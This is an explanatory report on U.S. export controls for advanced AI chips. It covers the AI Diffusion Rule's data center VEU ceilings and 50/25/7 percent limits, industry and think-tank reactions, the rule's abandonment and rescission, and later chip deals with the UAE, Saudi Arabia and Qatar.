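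For computer security, the company had to follow National Security Agency guidance and keep records of how customers used its systems. If it stored a controlled model's weights and someone could extract them through a connection within six months, it had to restrict that connection to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface.

Anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of a D:5 country or Macau could not have unescorted access to the data center. Former employees of companies based in those places needed extra vetting. BIS set these restrictions by work history and did not mention nationality.

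The company had to stop relying on advanced AI chips and certain networking equipment made by companies based in D:5 countries or Macau, and on equipment and services that the Federal Communications Commission lists as security threats. An operator with a lot of Chinese networking equipment might have had to rebuild much of its network. The company also had to arrange secure transport for its chips with the supplier, inspect them on arrival, and report theft or tampering to BIS within 30 days.

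After approval, the company would have had to report twice a year on its advanced chips at each site, including any that had broken or left its possession. It also would have had to keep records for five years and cooperate with audits of its records and facilities. If it broke the conditions, BIS could have revoked its status in one country or worldwide and refused future export licenses.

A National VEU could also have lost its status through no fault of its own, if either government withdrew from their agreement. In 2025, BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations* ended approvals in China under the general VEU program. An applicant would have had to weigh the risk of losing its status before spending heavily on a building designed to American specifications.

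### The ceilings on National VEUs

BIS limited how much computing power each National VEU could have in a country. The table gives these limits in H100s, rounded to the nearest 10,000.

| Period | Ceiling per company per country (million TPP) | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
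| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

The figures are running totals. A company that had installed 40,000 H100s by March 2025 could have added 20,000 in the next quarter. Several National VEUs could operate in the same country. By 2027, a single approved company could have owned more than six times the computing power allocated to all of its country's other buyers combined.

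BIS said it set the ceilings about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster it expected a developer to need for the most advanced models. The ceiling for early 2026 therefore implies that BIS expected leading developers to need about 120,000 H100s in early 2025, and the next year's ceiling implies about 320,000 in early 2026. The ceiling was not scheduled to rise during 2027, so it would have been nearly two years behind by the end of that year unless BIS raised it.

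The delay was meant to give the United States time to learn what a new generation of models could do before the means to build them spread abroad. But the ceilings limited computing power, and a company might have used its chips more efficiently than BIS assumed. DeepSeek had already made up for some of the H800's weaknesses through engineering. A company could also have obtained approvals in several countries and trained one model across its data centers there, although the distance between them would have made this harder.

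The ceilings would not have kept National VEUs below the 10^26-operation threshold for controlled models either. At their theoretical peak, the 40,000 H100s allowed in early 2025 could perform that many operations in about a month, and 320,000 could do so in less than four days. BIS relied on a separate condition to stop National VEUs from training such models.

### The ban on training for outsiders

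Without BIS's permission, a VEU could not train a controlled model outside Tier 1 or rent computing power to a company from outside Tier 1 for that purpose. BIS wanted to prevent Chinese companies from renting access abroad to chips they could not buy. Gibson Dunn describes the exceptions as conditional on not providing AI infrastructure services to users from Tier 3, but the VEU guidelines do not match that description exactly.

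The condition was broader in that it applied equally to customers from Poland, India and China, but it was much narrower in scope because it covered only the training of models controlled under entry 4E091, which was still empty in January 2025. Under this condition alone, a Chinese company could have rented enough chips to train a model as large as any then in existence. Other parts of the EAR would still have barred customers such as Chinese military organizations, and BIS could have imposed stricter terms on a particular National VEU.

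Customers could also fine-tune an existing controlled model, as long as the extra training took no more than 25 percent of the operations used to train the original. They could rent chips for inference (running a finished model). BIS said it would prohibit inference at approved data centers abroad only if it placed equivalent restrictions on data centers in the United States.

The condition would have been hard to enforce. A cloud company can count how many hours a customer rents its chips, but it may not know what the customer is computing. The ban applied to training a controlled model "in whole or in part," so a customer could not lawfully divide the work among several providers. But each provider would have seen only its own part, which might not have looked close to the threshold.

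BIS also warned cloud companies in the United States that training a controlled model for the American subsidiary of a company from outside Tier 1 could lead to an illegal export if the subsidiary sent the weights to its parent. The rule did not prohibit the service, but the cloud company was supposed to ask what the customer planned to do with the model.

### Whom the design favored

BIS presented the data center program as an exchange in which companies met American security requirements and gained predictable access to chips. VEU status substantially benefited a large Tier 2 operator, which could then plan several years of construction around published ceilings. Otherwise, it could buy 1,700 H100s a year or compete with every other buyer for a share of its country's 50,000.

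Large American cloud companies could most easily have borne the cost of qualifying. A company that already sold cloud services to U.S. agencies would have known the FedRAMP process and the firms that do the assessments, while an operator in India or Saudi Arabia might have had to start from nothing. Many of the costs, such as guards, audits and compliance staff, also do not grow in proportion to the number of chips, so a company with large data centers would have paid less per chip.

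The rule added to this advantage. To operate in ten Tier 2 countries, an Indian company needed ten National VEU approvals and perhaps agreements between the U.S. government and all ten countries' governments. An American company could operate in all ten with one Universal VEU approval if it kept at least half of its computing power in the United States and stayed within limits on the share it placed outside Tier 1. The Indian company also had to give the U.S. government its customer list, which might have driven some customers to an American competitor that didn't have to share its list.

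Washington had some reason to treat the two differently. It can investigate and punish an American company more easily than a foreign one, and a host government would probably find it harder to pressure a company with most of its chips elsewhere. But the distinction depended on where a company was based, so a Polish operator with security as good as Microsoft's would still have been limited to National VEU status.

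Midsize buyers had the fewest options. A hospital or start-up that needed a few hundred chips could use LPP with little paperwork and no special security. A company that wanted 5,000 H100s at once was over the LPP limit but might have been too small to justify a National VEU application. It would have had to seek an individual license under the national cap, which larger buyers might already have used up.

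### Whether anyone qualified, and what remains

It is unclear whether any company ever received data center VEU status. BIS was supposed to add each approved company to a public list in the EAR, but the January 2025 rule added no names to it. The government prepared for shipments. The notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* gave exporters one code for declaring shipments to Universal VEUs and another for National VEUs, but this does not show that anyone used the codes.

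Companies also had little time to apply before most of them lost the incentive to. The original program was just over three months old when BIS divided it, and BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule four months later. A data center in Poland or India then had no reason to accept American audits to avoid a license requirement that BIS was not enforcing. VEU status would have remained useful in the Gulf, where exporters still needed licenses under the 2023 rules.

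*15 CFR Part 740*, which contains the EAR's license exceptions, still included AIA, ACM and LPP in August 2026, long after BIS had abandoned the policy behind them. It also had a separate list of approved consignees and end users for advanced computing items, so BIS had more than one way to name trusted buyers in advance.

In November 2026, BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which had created those three exceptions and divided VEUs into Universal and National. AIA has lost its purpose in any case, because ordinary buyers in Tier 1 countries no longer need a license. The rescission did not necessarily end the original data center program, which came from a separate rule, and BIS's (2026) press release announcing the new rule does not mention validated end users. BIS chose a simpler test of trust for the five countries it added to the license requirement. According to Morrison Foerster,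 qualifying buyers with a U.S. headquarters or parent are excluded from the requirement if the seller reports the transactions.

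## Could American cloud companies operate worldwide under the rule?

The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a large American cloud company build data centers in almost any country outside Country Group D:5 and Macau, but it limited how much of the company's computing power could be abroad. At least half had to stay in the United States, and the biggest companies probably already met that condition in early 2025. The limits were a greater problem for small providers, companies with large plans in a single Tier 2 country, and companies whose business was growing much faster abroad than at home.

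### The three limits

The guidelines for Universal VEUs restricted where a company could install its advanced AI chips:

- No more than 25 percent of its AI computing power could be outside Tier 1.
- No more than 7 percent could be in any one Tier 2 country.
- If the company was based in the United States, no more than 50 percent could be outside the country.

BIS measured computing power in TPP and counted all the advanced AI chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned, including those in rented buildings. Chips that belonged to a local partner did not count, although both the owner and the operator needed VEU status. An American company that ran a data center for an approved Indian partner could therefore have operated more computing power in India than its own 7 percent limit.

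The table shows the limits for American companies of four sizes, in H100-equivalents (computing power expressed as a number of H100s).

| Company's total | Minimum in the United States | Maximum outside Tier 1 | Maximum in one Tier 2 country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,400 |
| 200,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 14,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 | 70,000 |
| 5,000,000 | 2,500,000 | 1,250,000 | 350,000 |

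A company with a million H100-equivalents could have put 70,000 of them in Malaysia. That is more than Malaysia's national allocation of about 50,000, and the company's chips would not have counted against it. Three other American companies of the same size could each have done the same.

A Universal VEU also had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips from one country to another under its authorization. Cloud companies sometimes shift equipment to follow demand, and the notice period would have slowed them down.

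### Growing at the limit

Because the limits were percentages, a company that had reached one could expand in Tier 2 only by expanding elsewhere too. Suppose the company with a million H100-equivalents already had 70,000 in Malaysia and wanted to add 10,000. Its total would have to be large enough for 80,000 to be 7 percent of it:

80,000 ÷ 0.07 = about 1,143,000

The company would need about 143,000 more H100-equivalents, 10,000 in Malaysia and 133,000 elsewhere. Each additional chip in Malaysia would require about 13 more in other countries. The other two limits were less demanding. The 25 percent limit required three more chips in Tier 1 for each one added in Tier 2, and the 50 percent limit required one more in the United States for each one added abroad.

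Oracle, an American software and cloud company, was the rule's most outspoken critic. Its executive vice president, Ken Glueck, objected to this link between unrelated data centers. In *America Last?*, Glueck (2025) pointed out that a company could earn the right to send more chips abroad by installing chips in the United States for a purpose unrelated to national security, such as business software. In his view, whether a given number of chips in a country was dangerous didn't depend on how many the company had installed at home.

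This is a good objection if the purpose is to stop diversion, because the risk that someone will smuggle chips from Malaysia to China does not depend on how many chips their owner has in Texas. But BIS also wanted most of the world's capacity to train advanced models to stay in the United States and Tier 1, and a limit based on shares serves that purpose. The choice of 25 and 7 percent is harder to explain, because BIS described how it chose the ceilings for National VEUs but gave no similar calculation for these percentages.

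### Small providers

With universal status, an American provider with 20,000 H100-equivalents could have installed up to 5,000 across several Tier 2 countries, but only 1,400 in any one of them. An ordinary company in one of those countries could have bought about 1,700 a year without being vetted, under the exception for small orders. The American provider would also have had to secure and audit its data centers to the same standard as Microsoft's.

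The provider would also have had trouble growing. To add 1,000 chips in a country where it already had 1,400, it would have needed to add more than 13,000 elsewhere, increasing its total by about 70 percent. A company with 5 million chips could have added the same 1,000 without coming near any limit, unless it already had hundreds of thousands in that country.

A small provider planning to build heavily in one country might have done better with National VEU status, which required a separate approval for each country but had fixed ceilings instead of percentage limits. The National VEU ceiling for 2027 was 320,000 H100s in a Tier 2 country. To place that many there, a company with Universal VEU status would have needed more than 4.5 million in total.

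### Was most of the world closed?

Glueck called the limits the "50/25/7 percent" rule. He divided 25 by 7 and concluded that the limits effectively reduced the number of Tier 2 countries from 143, by his count, to about three and a half.

His division gives the number of countries in which a company could have reached the 7 percent maximum. A company could have operated in many more by putting fewer chips in each. The company with a million H100-equivalents could have installed 25,000 in each of ten Tier 2 countries, or about 1,700 in each of the 143. Clusters of 1,700 are too small to train a leading model, but they could run finished models for local customers.

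*The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, made a more careful version of the argument. Brookings expected each approved company to pick the three countries where it could sell the most and fill its 7 percent limit in each, using 21 points of its overall 25 percent limit. Large markets such as India and Brazil would be the most likely choices, but even they would often run short, and most other countries would get very little. Brookings also expected the shortage to raise prices, benefiting the approved companies, which would then lobby to keep newcomers out.

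That could have happened if the largest companies had all been close to their limits and preferred the same countries. But Brookings described the percentages as limits on approved companies' shipments to customers, when they applied to chips that a cloud company owned. If Microsoft and Google had both passed over Kenya, a Kenyan company could still have bought chips from Nvidia under the small-order exception or the national allocation, or applied for National VEU status.

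CSIS, using figures from SemiAnalysis, put more than 75 percent of AI data center capacity in the United States and the other Tier 1 countries, where companies could keep buying chips almost freely. Even if sales to the rest of the world had stopped completely, American companies' loss would have been closer to a quarter of the global chip market than to the 80 percent that Glueck (2025) predicted in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, an earlier post about a leaked draft of the rule.

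Glueck had a better point about what cloud companies use the chips for. He wrote that hundreds or even thousands of commercial data centers around the world already contained GPUs, mostly in numbers far too small to train a leading model. Banks use them to detect fraud, and hospitals use them to analyze scans. He thought BIS should have regulated only the few enormous sites that could train such models, which use too much electricity to hide. BIS instead counted every advanced AI chip a company owned, so a chip that helped a Polish bank detect fraud counted against the limit as much as one in a cluster built to train models. This made the limits simpler to check, and a company can often move chips from one kind of work to another.

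Glueck also argued that the security conditions would have been impossible to meet abroad, because one part of the FedRAMP High standard requires data centers to be under U.S. jurisdiction. BIS is unlikely to have intended to impose that requirement, since it asked for security "consistent with" FedRAMP High in a program meant for foreign sites. Still, a company would have wanted BIS to confirm this in writing before spending billions.

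### What the other companies said

Oracle wanted BIS to withdraw the whole rule and start again with public consultation, while Microsoft wanted to keep much of it. In its February 2025 blog post *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep in the AI global race*, Microsoft supported the security standards for data centers and the restrictions on how adversaries could use AI services, and asked for more money for the Commerce Department to enforce them. It objected to the numerical limits and to putting countries such as Poland, India and Israel in a second tier.

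Microsoft's main complaint was that customers in Tier 2 had begun to doubt whether it could supply them in the future. A bank or ministry that moves its systems to one company's cloud may depend on that company for a decade or more, so it wants to know that the company will be able to add capacity. Under the rule, that would have depended partly on how fast the company grew in other countries. The customer might hesitate even if Microsoft was far below its limit. Microsoft warned that some customers would turn to Chinese suppliers instead.

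The company's own figures suggest that it was well below the 7 percent limit in Poland, one of its examples. It planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in a single year and had just announced a $700 million expansion of its Polish data centers, which is less than 1 percent of that amount. Spending is only a rough guide to computing power, but the company could have invested several times as much in Poland and stayed under the limit.

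Oracle had more to lose because it planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would probably take it over the 7 percent limit. If computing power cost the same everywhere, Oracle would have needed about $93 billion of AI data centers worldwide to keep its Malaysian plans within the limit. This difference may help explain why the two companies took such different positions.

Chip companies also opposed the rule. On the day BIS released it, Nvidia called it a "200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret" and said it would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers, although BIS had exempted most sales of gaming chips outside D:5 countries. Nvidia had a direct interest in the outcome because it earned more from chip sales abroad than in the United States, according to Fortune (2025). Before the release, two trade associations, the Semiconductor Industry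 Association and SEMI, had complained to President Biden in a letter (Virtualization Review, 2025).

### Did the rule favor American cloud companies?

CSIS thought the rule would push Tier 2 countries toward American cloud companies because of how data centers are financed. A developer in Malaysia, for example, borrows heavily to buy land, power equipment and cooling systems, and must repay the loans even if the building has no chips in it. The developer loses money every month it waits for National VEU approval. An American company that already has Universal status can fill the building right away, so the developer will probably rent to it.

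The customers would then find it hard to leave, because they would have trained their staff on the American company's tools, stored their data with it and written programs for Nvidia chips. CSIS expected that moving to a supplier such as Huawei would become prohibitively expensive over time.

The Carnegie Endowment also thought American companies could work within the limits, writing that they could keep making large investments in most of the world without seeking a license each time. Officials wanted these companies to decide who got access to advanced computing in countries that Washington did not fully trust. Carnegie added the conditions that BIS process applications quickly and that the United States make it easier to build power plants and data centers at home.

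Glueck rejected the claim that the rule protected American cloud companies from foreign competitors, writing, "We need government to get out of the way." His company's position shows a weakness in CSIS's argument. A Malaysian developer could rent to an American company only until that company reached its 7 percent limit, and CSIS itself noted that this would make it harder for developers to find large tenants. The rule could also have allowed an approved local company to grow larger in a single country than an American one. By the end of 2025, an Indian National VEU could have had 100,000 H100s in India, while an American company with a million in total could have had only 70,000 there.

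The limits also worked against one of the rule's own goals, which was for the world's AI to run on American technology. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025), by three analysts at the research firm Rhodium Group, examines the idea that the United States could make other countries dependent on its technology before China had an alternative to sell. It describes the rule as the most obvious obstacle to this plan, because the rule restricted the American companies that were supposed to carry it out. The Biden administration wanted those companies to supply the world but also wanted most of the chips to stay in the United States. Companies can partly meet both aims by serving foreign customers from American data centers, but some customers need a data center nearby.

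On balance, the rule would have helped the largest American companies compete against smaller American and foreign rivals, but limited their own growth in the Tier 2 countries where they were most successful. Goujon and colleagues thought foreign governments might bring competition cases in response if the rule appeared to favor American companies too much.

Some AI developers supported the approach. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised it in the *Wall Street Journal* with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Anthropic sells access to its models and keeps their weights private. Goujon and colleagues observed that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI presented their position as a matter of national security but also had a business interest in making it harder for foreign competitors to emerge. Cloud companies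 had the opposite interest, since they profit from renting out computing power wherever there is demand. Carnegie considered some of the industry's opposition self-serving too. The location of the chips is better evidence of which side was right about the limits than either side's interests.

### Where the computing power was

According to the SemiAnalysis figures, more than 50 percent of AI data center capacity is in the United States and more than 75 percent is in Tier 1 as a whole. These percentages closely match the rule's limits, so its supporters argued that it would change little at first.

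The figures cover all data centers, so they can hide large differences between companies. If the industry had 24 percent of its capacity outside Tier 1, some companies might have had 10 percent there and others 40. Microsoft is one of the hyperscalers, the few cloud companies that run very large data centers in many countries. It wrote that more than half of its $80 billion would go to the United States and that a "solid majority" of its computing power would stay there. That meets the 50 percent limit, but it doesn't show how much room Microsoft had left.

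The rule would have required companies to report exact counts to BIS every February and August, but BIS abandoned it first. Companies' building plans are the best public evidence for the years since then. SemiAnalysis projected that through 2027, planned capacity in North America would be about four times that of Asia-Pacific and about four times that of Europe and the Middle East combined, giving North America roughly two-thirds of the total. It also expected ten or more campuses of about a gigawatt each to open in the United States within two years. If companies carried out these plans, most companies would still meet the 50 percent limit today.

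It is less certain that companies could have stayed within the 25 and 7 percent limits. CSIS counted four Tier 2 countries with more than a gigawatt of planned AI data center capacity, compared with nine in Tier 1. Tier 2 capacity was concentrated in a few places, especially Malaysia and India. Because the 7 percent limit applied to each country separately, a company could have met the other two limits easily and still been unable to expand in Malaysia.

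Goujon and colleagues concluded that the limits were meant more to steer future construction than to move existing chips. The limits would have constrained companies more if demand had grown faster in Tier 2 than elsewhere. Suppose a company had a million H100-equivalents, with 200,000 of them, or 20 percent, in Tier 2. If its total grew by half in a year while its Tier 2 business doubled, it would have 400,000 out of 1.5 million there, or almost 27 percent. That would put it 25,000 over the 25 percent limit.

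### Does a data center have to be near its customers?

BIS did not limit how many foreign customers a cloud company could serve. A company that had reached the 7 percent limit in Indonesia could still have sold AI services to Indonesians from data centers in Australia, which was in Tier 1. CSIS expected such a shift and thought Australia would gain the most. Australia had about 3 gigawatts of planned capacity, good conditions for solar power, and three large developers that already built mainly for hyperscalers.

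How well this works depends on what the customer is doing. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a signal takes at least 55 milliseconds to make the round trip of about 11,000 kilometers between Jakarta and Sydney. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would not notice, but the delay might be too long for a factory that uses AI to control fast-moving machines. Microsoft gave low latency (short delays) as one reason to build in customers' own countries.

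Some governments also require companies to store certain data, such as health or payment records, within their borders, and some public agencies will use only a "sovereign cloud" under national control. Glueck asked how the rule would treat these services, as well as banks that keep a cloud company's equipment in their own buildings. The rule partly settled this by counting only chips that the cloud company owned. If a bank bought the chips itself, they did not count toward the cloud company's percentages, but the bank needed its own exception or license. If the cloud company kept ownership, as is common, the chips counted toward its 7 percent.

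Companies usually put the chips in a training cluster close together, but the cluster can be far from the people who will eventually use the model. A company could train its models in Texas without losing anything. Inference, which means running a finished model, benefits more from being near the user.

Goujon and colleagues reported that cloud companies expected to use a growing share of their computing power for inference. This was partly because of new reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering and so need more computing power for each question. If inference grew, companies would want to put more of their chips abroad, and the limits would hold back ordinary services that BIS said it did not want to restrict. BIS could have reduced this problem by applying the percentages only to large clusters.

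### Electricity

Cloud companies also choose sites based on whether they can get enough power. Goujon and colleagues estimated how much more electricity generation countries had added than their growing demand required. Over the previous five years, the United States had added an average surplus of 90 terawatt-hours a year, enough to run about 10 gigawatts of data centers around the clock. That was the most of any Tier 1 country and three times as much as Germany, the next highest. China had by far the largest surplus of any country, at more than 400 terawatt-hours. The rest of the top ten were six Tier 1 countries and three Tier 2 countries: Brazil, Mexico and Indonesia.

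By this measure, companies had enough electricity in Tier 1 to follow the rule, at least in the near term. But a national surplus doesn't guarantee power at a particular site, and several of the most ambitious projects were in Tier 2 because their sites had unusual advantages. In Brazil, Scala Data Centers proposed a 4.75-gigawatt campus beside an idle 3-gigawatt substation, in an area with undeveloped wind and hydroelectric power. The Gulf states had large energy reserves and governments willing to wait years for a return.

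According to SemiAnalysis, Google was considering 3 gigawatts of data centers near an energy park in Saudi Arabia. The 7 percent limit would have made it hard for a hyperscaler to fill a site that large. To own all the chips there, Google would have needed about 43 gigawatts of AI data centers worldwide, assuming its chips used power equally efficiently everywhere. It could instead have built a smaller site or let an approved Saudi company own some of the chips.

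## Why was the rule dropped, and how were chips licensed afterwards?

On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would not enforce it. BIS promised a replacement but published none for 18 months, and the old text stayed in the regulations. Meanwhile, the administration negotiated large chip sales to the Gulf states one country at a time and set up a program to help American companies sell AI abroad.

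### The reasons for dropping it

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the administration argued that the new requirements would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with paperwork, and that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status." The Associated Press's *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025) described the decision as a response to complaints from the technology industry and other countries.

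Diplomatic complaints were strongest in Europe, where Poland had asked for an explanation of its placement and the European Commission had objected to splitting EU members between two tiers. The split would have been awkward because EU companies normally sell goods to each other across borders without permission. A German company that bought chips under the Tier 1 exception would have had to promise not to pass them on to a Polish one.

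Supporters of the rule had answers to some of these objections. A Tier 2 government could have doubled its allocation by reaching an agreement with Washington, and the Carnegie Endowment thought American cloud companies could keep investing in most of the world. BIS could also have moved Poland or Israel into Tier 1 with a short amendment. Instead, it stopped enforcing the whole rule, including the data center security standards that Microsoft had asked it to keep.

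Some of the rule's critics shared its main aim. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that heavy restrictions could alienate allies and encourage them to find other suppliers. Egan noted that even close allies had begun calling for computing power that did not depend on the United States. But she also wanted to keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States and its closest allies, and to supply other partners with less powerful clusters. She warned that without safeguards, undemocratic countries with plenty of money and energy could build more computing power than the United States had.

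The administration did not want to relax the controls on China. On the same day, BIS warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips and of letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese AI models. It also published advice on spotting chip diversion.

Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* reported that a replacement policy might become part of the tariff negotiations then under way. Press reports in early 2026 described a draft that would have required licenses worldwide again and tied large orders to investment in the United States, but BIS did not adopt such a scheme. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026), an article for the law firm Holland & Knight, reported that there was still no replacement in June 2026. When BIS formally rescinded the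 AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it returned to requiring licenses for particular groups of countries.

### Which requirements still applied?

A press release cannot repeal a regulation, so the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) still contained a license requirement for advanced AI chips going to every country until November 2026. Anyone reading only the regulations would not have known that BIS was ignoring the requirement for most countries.

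The most serious confusion concerned the headquarters rule of November 2023, which covers Chinese-owned buyers anywhere. BIS had moved the part covering the most powerful chips (3A090.a) into the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters disagreed about whether the headquarters requirement for those chips had lapsed too.

Suppose a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company wanted to buy 1,000 H100s in early 2026. Exporters did not need a license at the time to sell to ordinary buyers in Singapore. A seller could argue that only the AI Diffusion Rule required a license for this sale. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told his enforcement staff not to enforce that rule, and the press release announcing this mentioned no exception for Chinese-owned buyers.

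BIS read its announcement more narrowly. In the press release, it had criticized the "new requirements" due to begin in May 2025, and the headquarters rule was more than a year old by then. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* makes the same distinction, noting that the announcement neither formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule nor changed any earlier license requirement.

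The narrower reading makes more sense. BIS had never moved the part of the headquarters rule that covers weaker chips, so under the sellers' reading a Chinese subsidiary in Singapore could have bought H100s freely but would have needed a license for less powerful chips. It is hard to believe that BIS intended this. Still, the sellers' mistake was understandable, because BIS had moved the requirement for more powerful chips into another rule and then told its staff to ignore that rule.

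On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that BIS's announcement that it would not enforce the rule was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. The announcement therefore could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt thought the practical effect would be small, because the office cannot make BIS enforce anything. But the finding meant that the policy exporters had relied on for a year might not have been legally valid.

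On May 31, 2026, in response to questions, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that it was still enforcing the 2023 license requirement for selling the most powerful chips to Chinese-owned buyers, so sellers to the Singapore subsidiary had needed a license all along. The confirmation came in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

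The requirement also became stricter when BIS moved it. *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, from the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that the 2023 version applied only if the seller knew that the buyer had a Chinese headquarters or parent. The 2025 version has no such condition for the most powerful chips, so BIS can penalize a seller who was deceived about a customer's ownership. This change, which came from the rule BIS abandoned, gives the agency a stronger tool against front companies.

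Some data centers had probably received chips without the required license. The EAR generally forbid anyone to use or service an item they know was exported illegally, so the guidance could have forced these data centers to switch off their machines. To prevent this, BIS wrote that "bona fide operators" who otherwise followed the EAR could keep using, storing, servicing and disposing of their chips "until further notice."

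BIS did not define a bona fide operator or say how long the permission would last, as Rosenbaum and Levitt point out. A data center operator would have found it hard to borrow against chips it might have to stop using. The permission also did not excuse the companies that had sold the chips. BIS referred them to its procedure for voluntarily reporting violations, which Greenberg Traurig took as a possible sign that BIS planned to investigate past sales.

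### The United Arab Emirates

After the United States dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters still needed licenses under the 2023 rules to ship advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates. But there was no longer a published allocation, so the number of chips was left to negotiation.

The arrangement built on the Biden administration's deal with the Emirati company G42. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. In November 2025, Microsoft reported that Biden-era licenses had allowed it to install the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE. It had received new licenses that September for GB300s, a much newer Nvidia chip, equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. Together, these equal about 26,000 H100s, measured by total processing performance (TPP).

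The two governments announced a much larger plan in May 2025, two days after BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Janet Egan, the plan included a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Even if every chip were only as powerful as an H100, one year's imports would be ten times the country's three-year allocation under the AI Diffusion Rule, although vetted companies could have imported more under separate ceilings. In return, the Emirates promised to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as the ones at home. Two months later, the governments were still working out the security measures.

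Licenses came more slowly than the announcement suggested. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. That authorization and Microsoft's new licenses together covered less than a tenth of the chips planned for a single year. Deliveries since then are difficult to track because U.S. law generally keeps license applications confidential.

In July 2026, BIS moved the United Arab Emirates into country group A:5, alongside close American allies, and listed buyers that could receive advanced AI chips without a license (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). Some of these buyers could also use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a license exception for many other sensitive goods, including military items.

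| Buyer in the Emirates | Advanced AI chips | STA for other goods |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license needed | Yes |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No license needed for now | No |
| Listed American AI companies and their subsidiaries | No license needed | Yes |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | License needed, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | No |
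| Other companies | License needed, unless BIS approves them on request | Only if BIS approves them |

The American companies include Amazon, Apple and xAI, according to the Reuters report *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). G42 and Core42 have until April 6, 2027 to "become U.S. companies." If they do not, they will have to apply to BIS to keep their status.

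*US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, explains that BIS has to approve recipients in the Emirates by name. Some press reports wrongly gave the impression that anyone there could now buy these goods freely. Being on the list is also not enough if another company will use the chips. In *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, a note from the law firm Skadden, Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) advise exporters to check the final recipient and every end user. A listed buyer can still need a license if the chips are for a use that the EAR restrict, such as work on weapons of mass destruction.

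BIS kept the license requirement for everyone else in the Emirates. By then it was enforcing the worldwide requirement only for certain country groups, and allies in A:5 were exempt, so moving the Emirates into A:5 would have freed all ordinary buyers there from needing a license. BIS announced that it would make an exception and keep enforcing the requirement in the Emirates. The legal basis for controlling sales of the most powerful chips to an ordinary Emirati company was therefore the text of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had called ill-conceived a year earlier.

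BIS justified the upgrade by praising the UAE's own export controls and noting that an American export control officer works there. It also cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and the UAE's help in the war against Iran that began in February 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presented the decision as a reward for that help.

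Military cooperation and investment do not make a partner's data centers harder to steal from, though they may be good reasons to favor that partner. BIS itself described the UAE as a logistics hub whose trade links smugglers might try to exploit. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called criticism of the upgrade inaccurate and argued that the upgrade would strengthen AI security. Core42 benefits directly from the decision, so its view is not independent evidence.

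### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

The Saudi agreement of May 2025 was mainly a set of deals between companies, with more than $80 billion of AI investment in both directions. That November, the Commerce Department authorized Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to buy the same number of chips as G42.

Qatar reached an agreement 18 months after the other two. The U.S. Department of Commerce published *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* on November 23, 2026 ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence," the administration's new term for AI). The department agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with up to 100,000 for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 for data centers in Qatar operated by American companies.

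The agreement limits the number of chips, not their TPP, so Qatar will be able to import more computing power as chips improve. Using CSIS's conversion, in which 13,000 GB300s match 50,000 H100s, QAI's share could be worth about 385,000 H100s:

100,000 × (50,000 ÷ 13,000) = about 385,000

The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited a vetted local company to 320,000 by the end of 2027. QAI could therefore end up with slightly more computing power than the Biden administration had planned to allow, or much more if it gets chips newer than the GB300.

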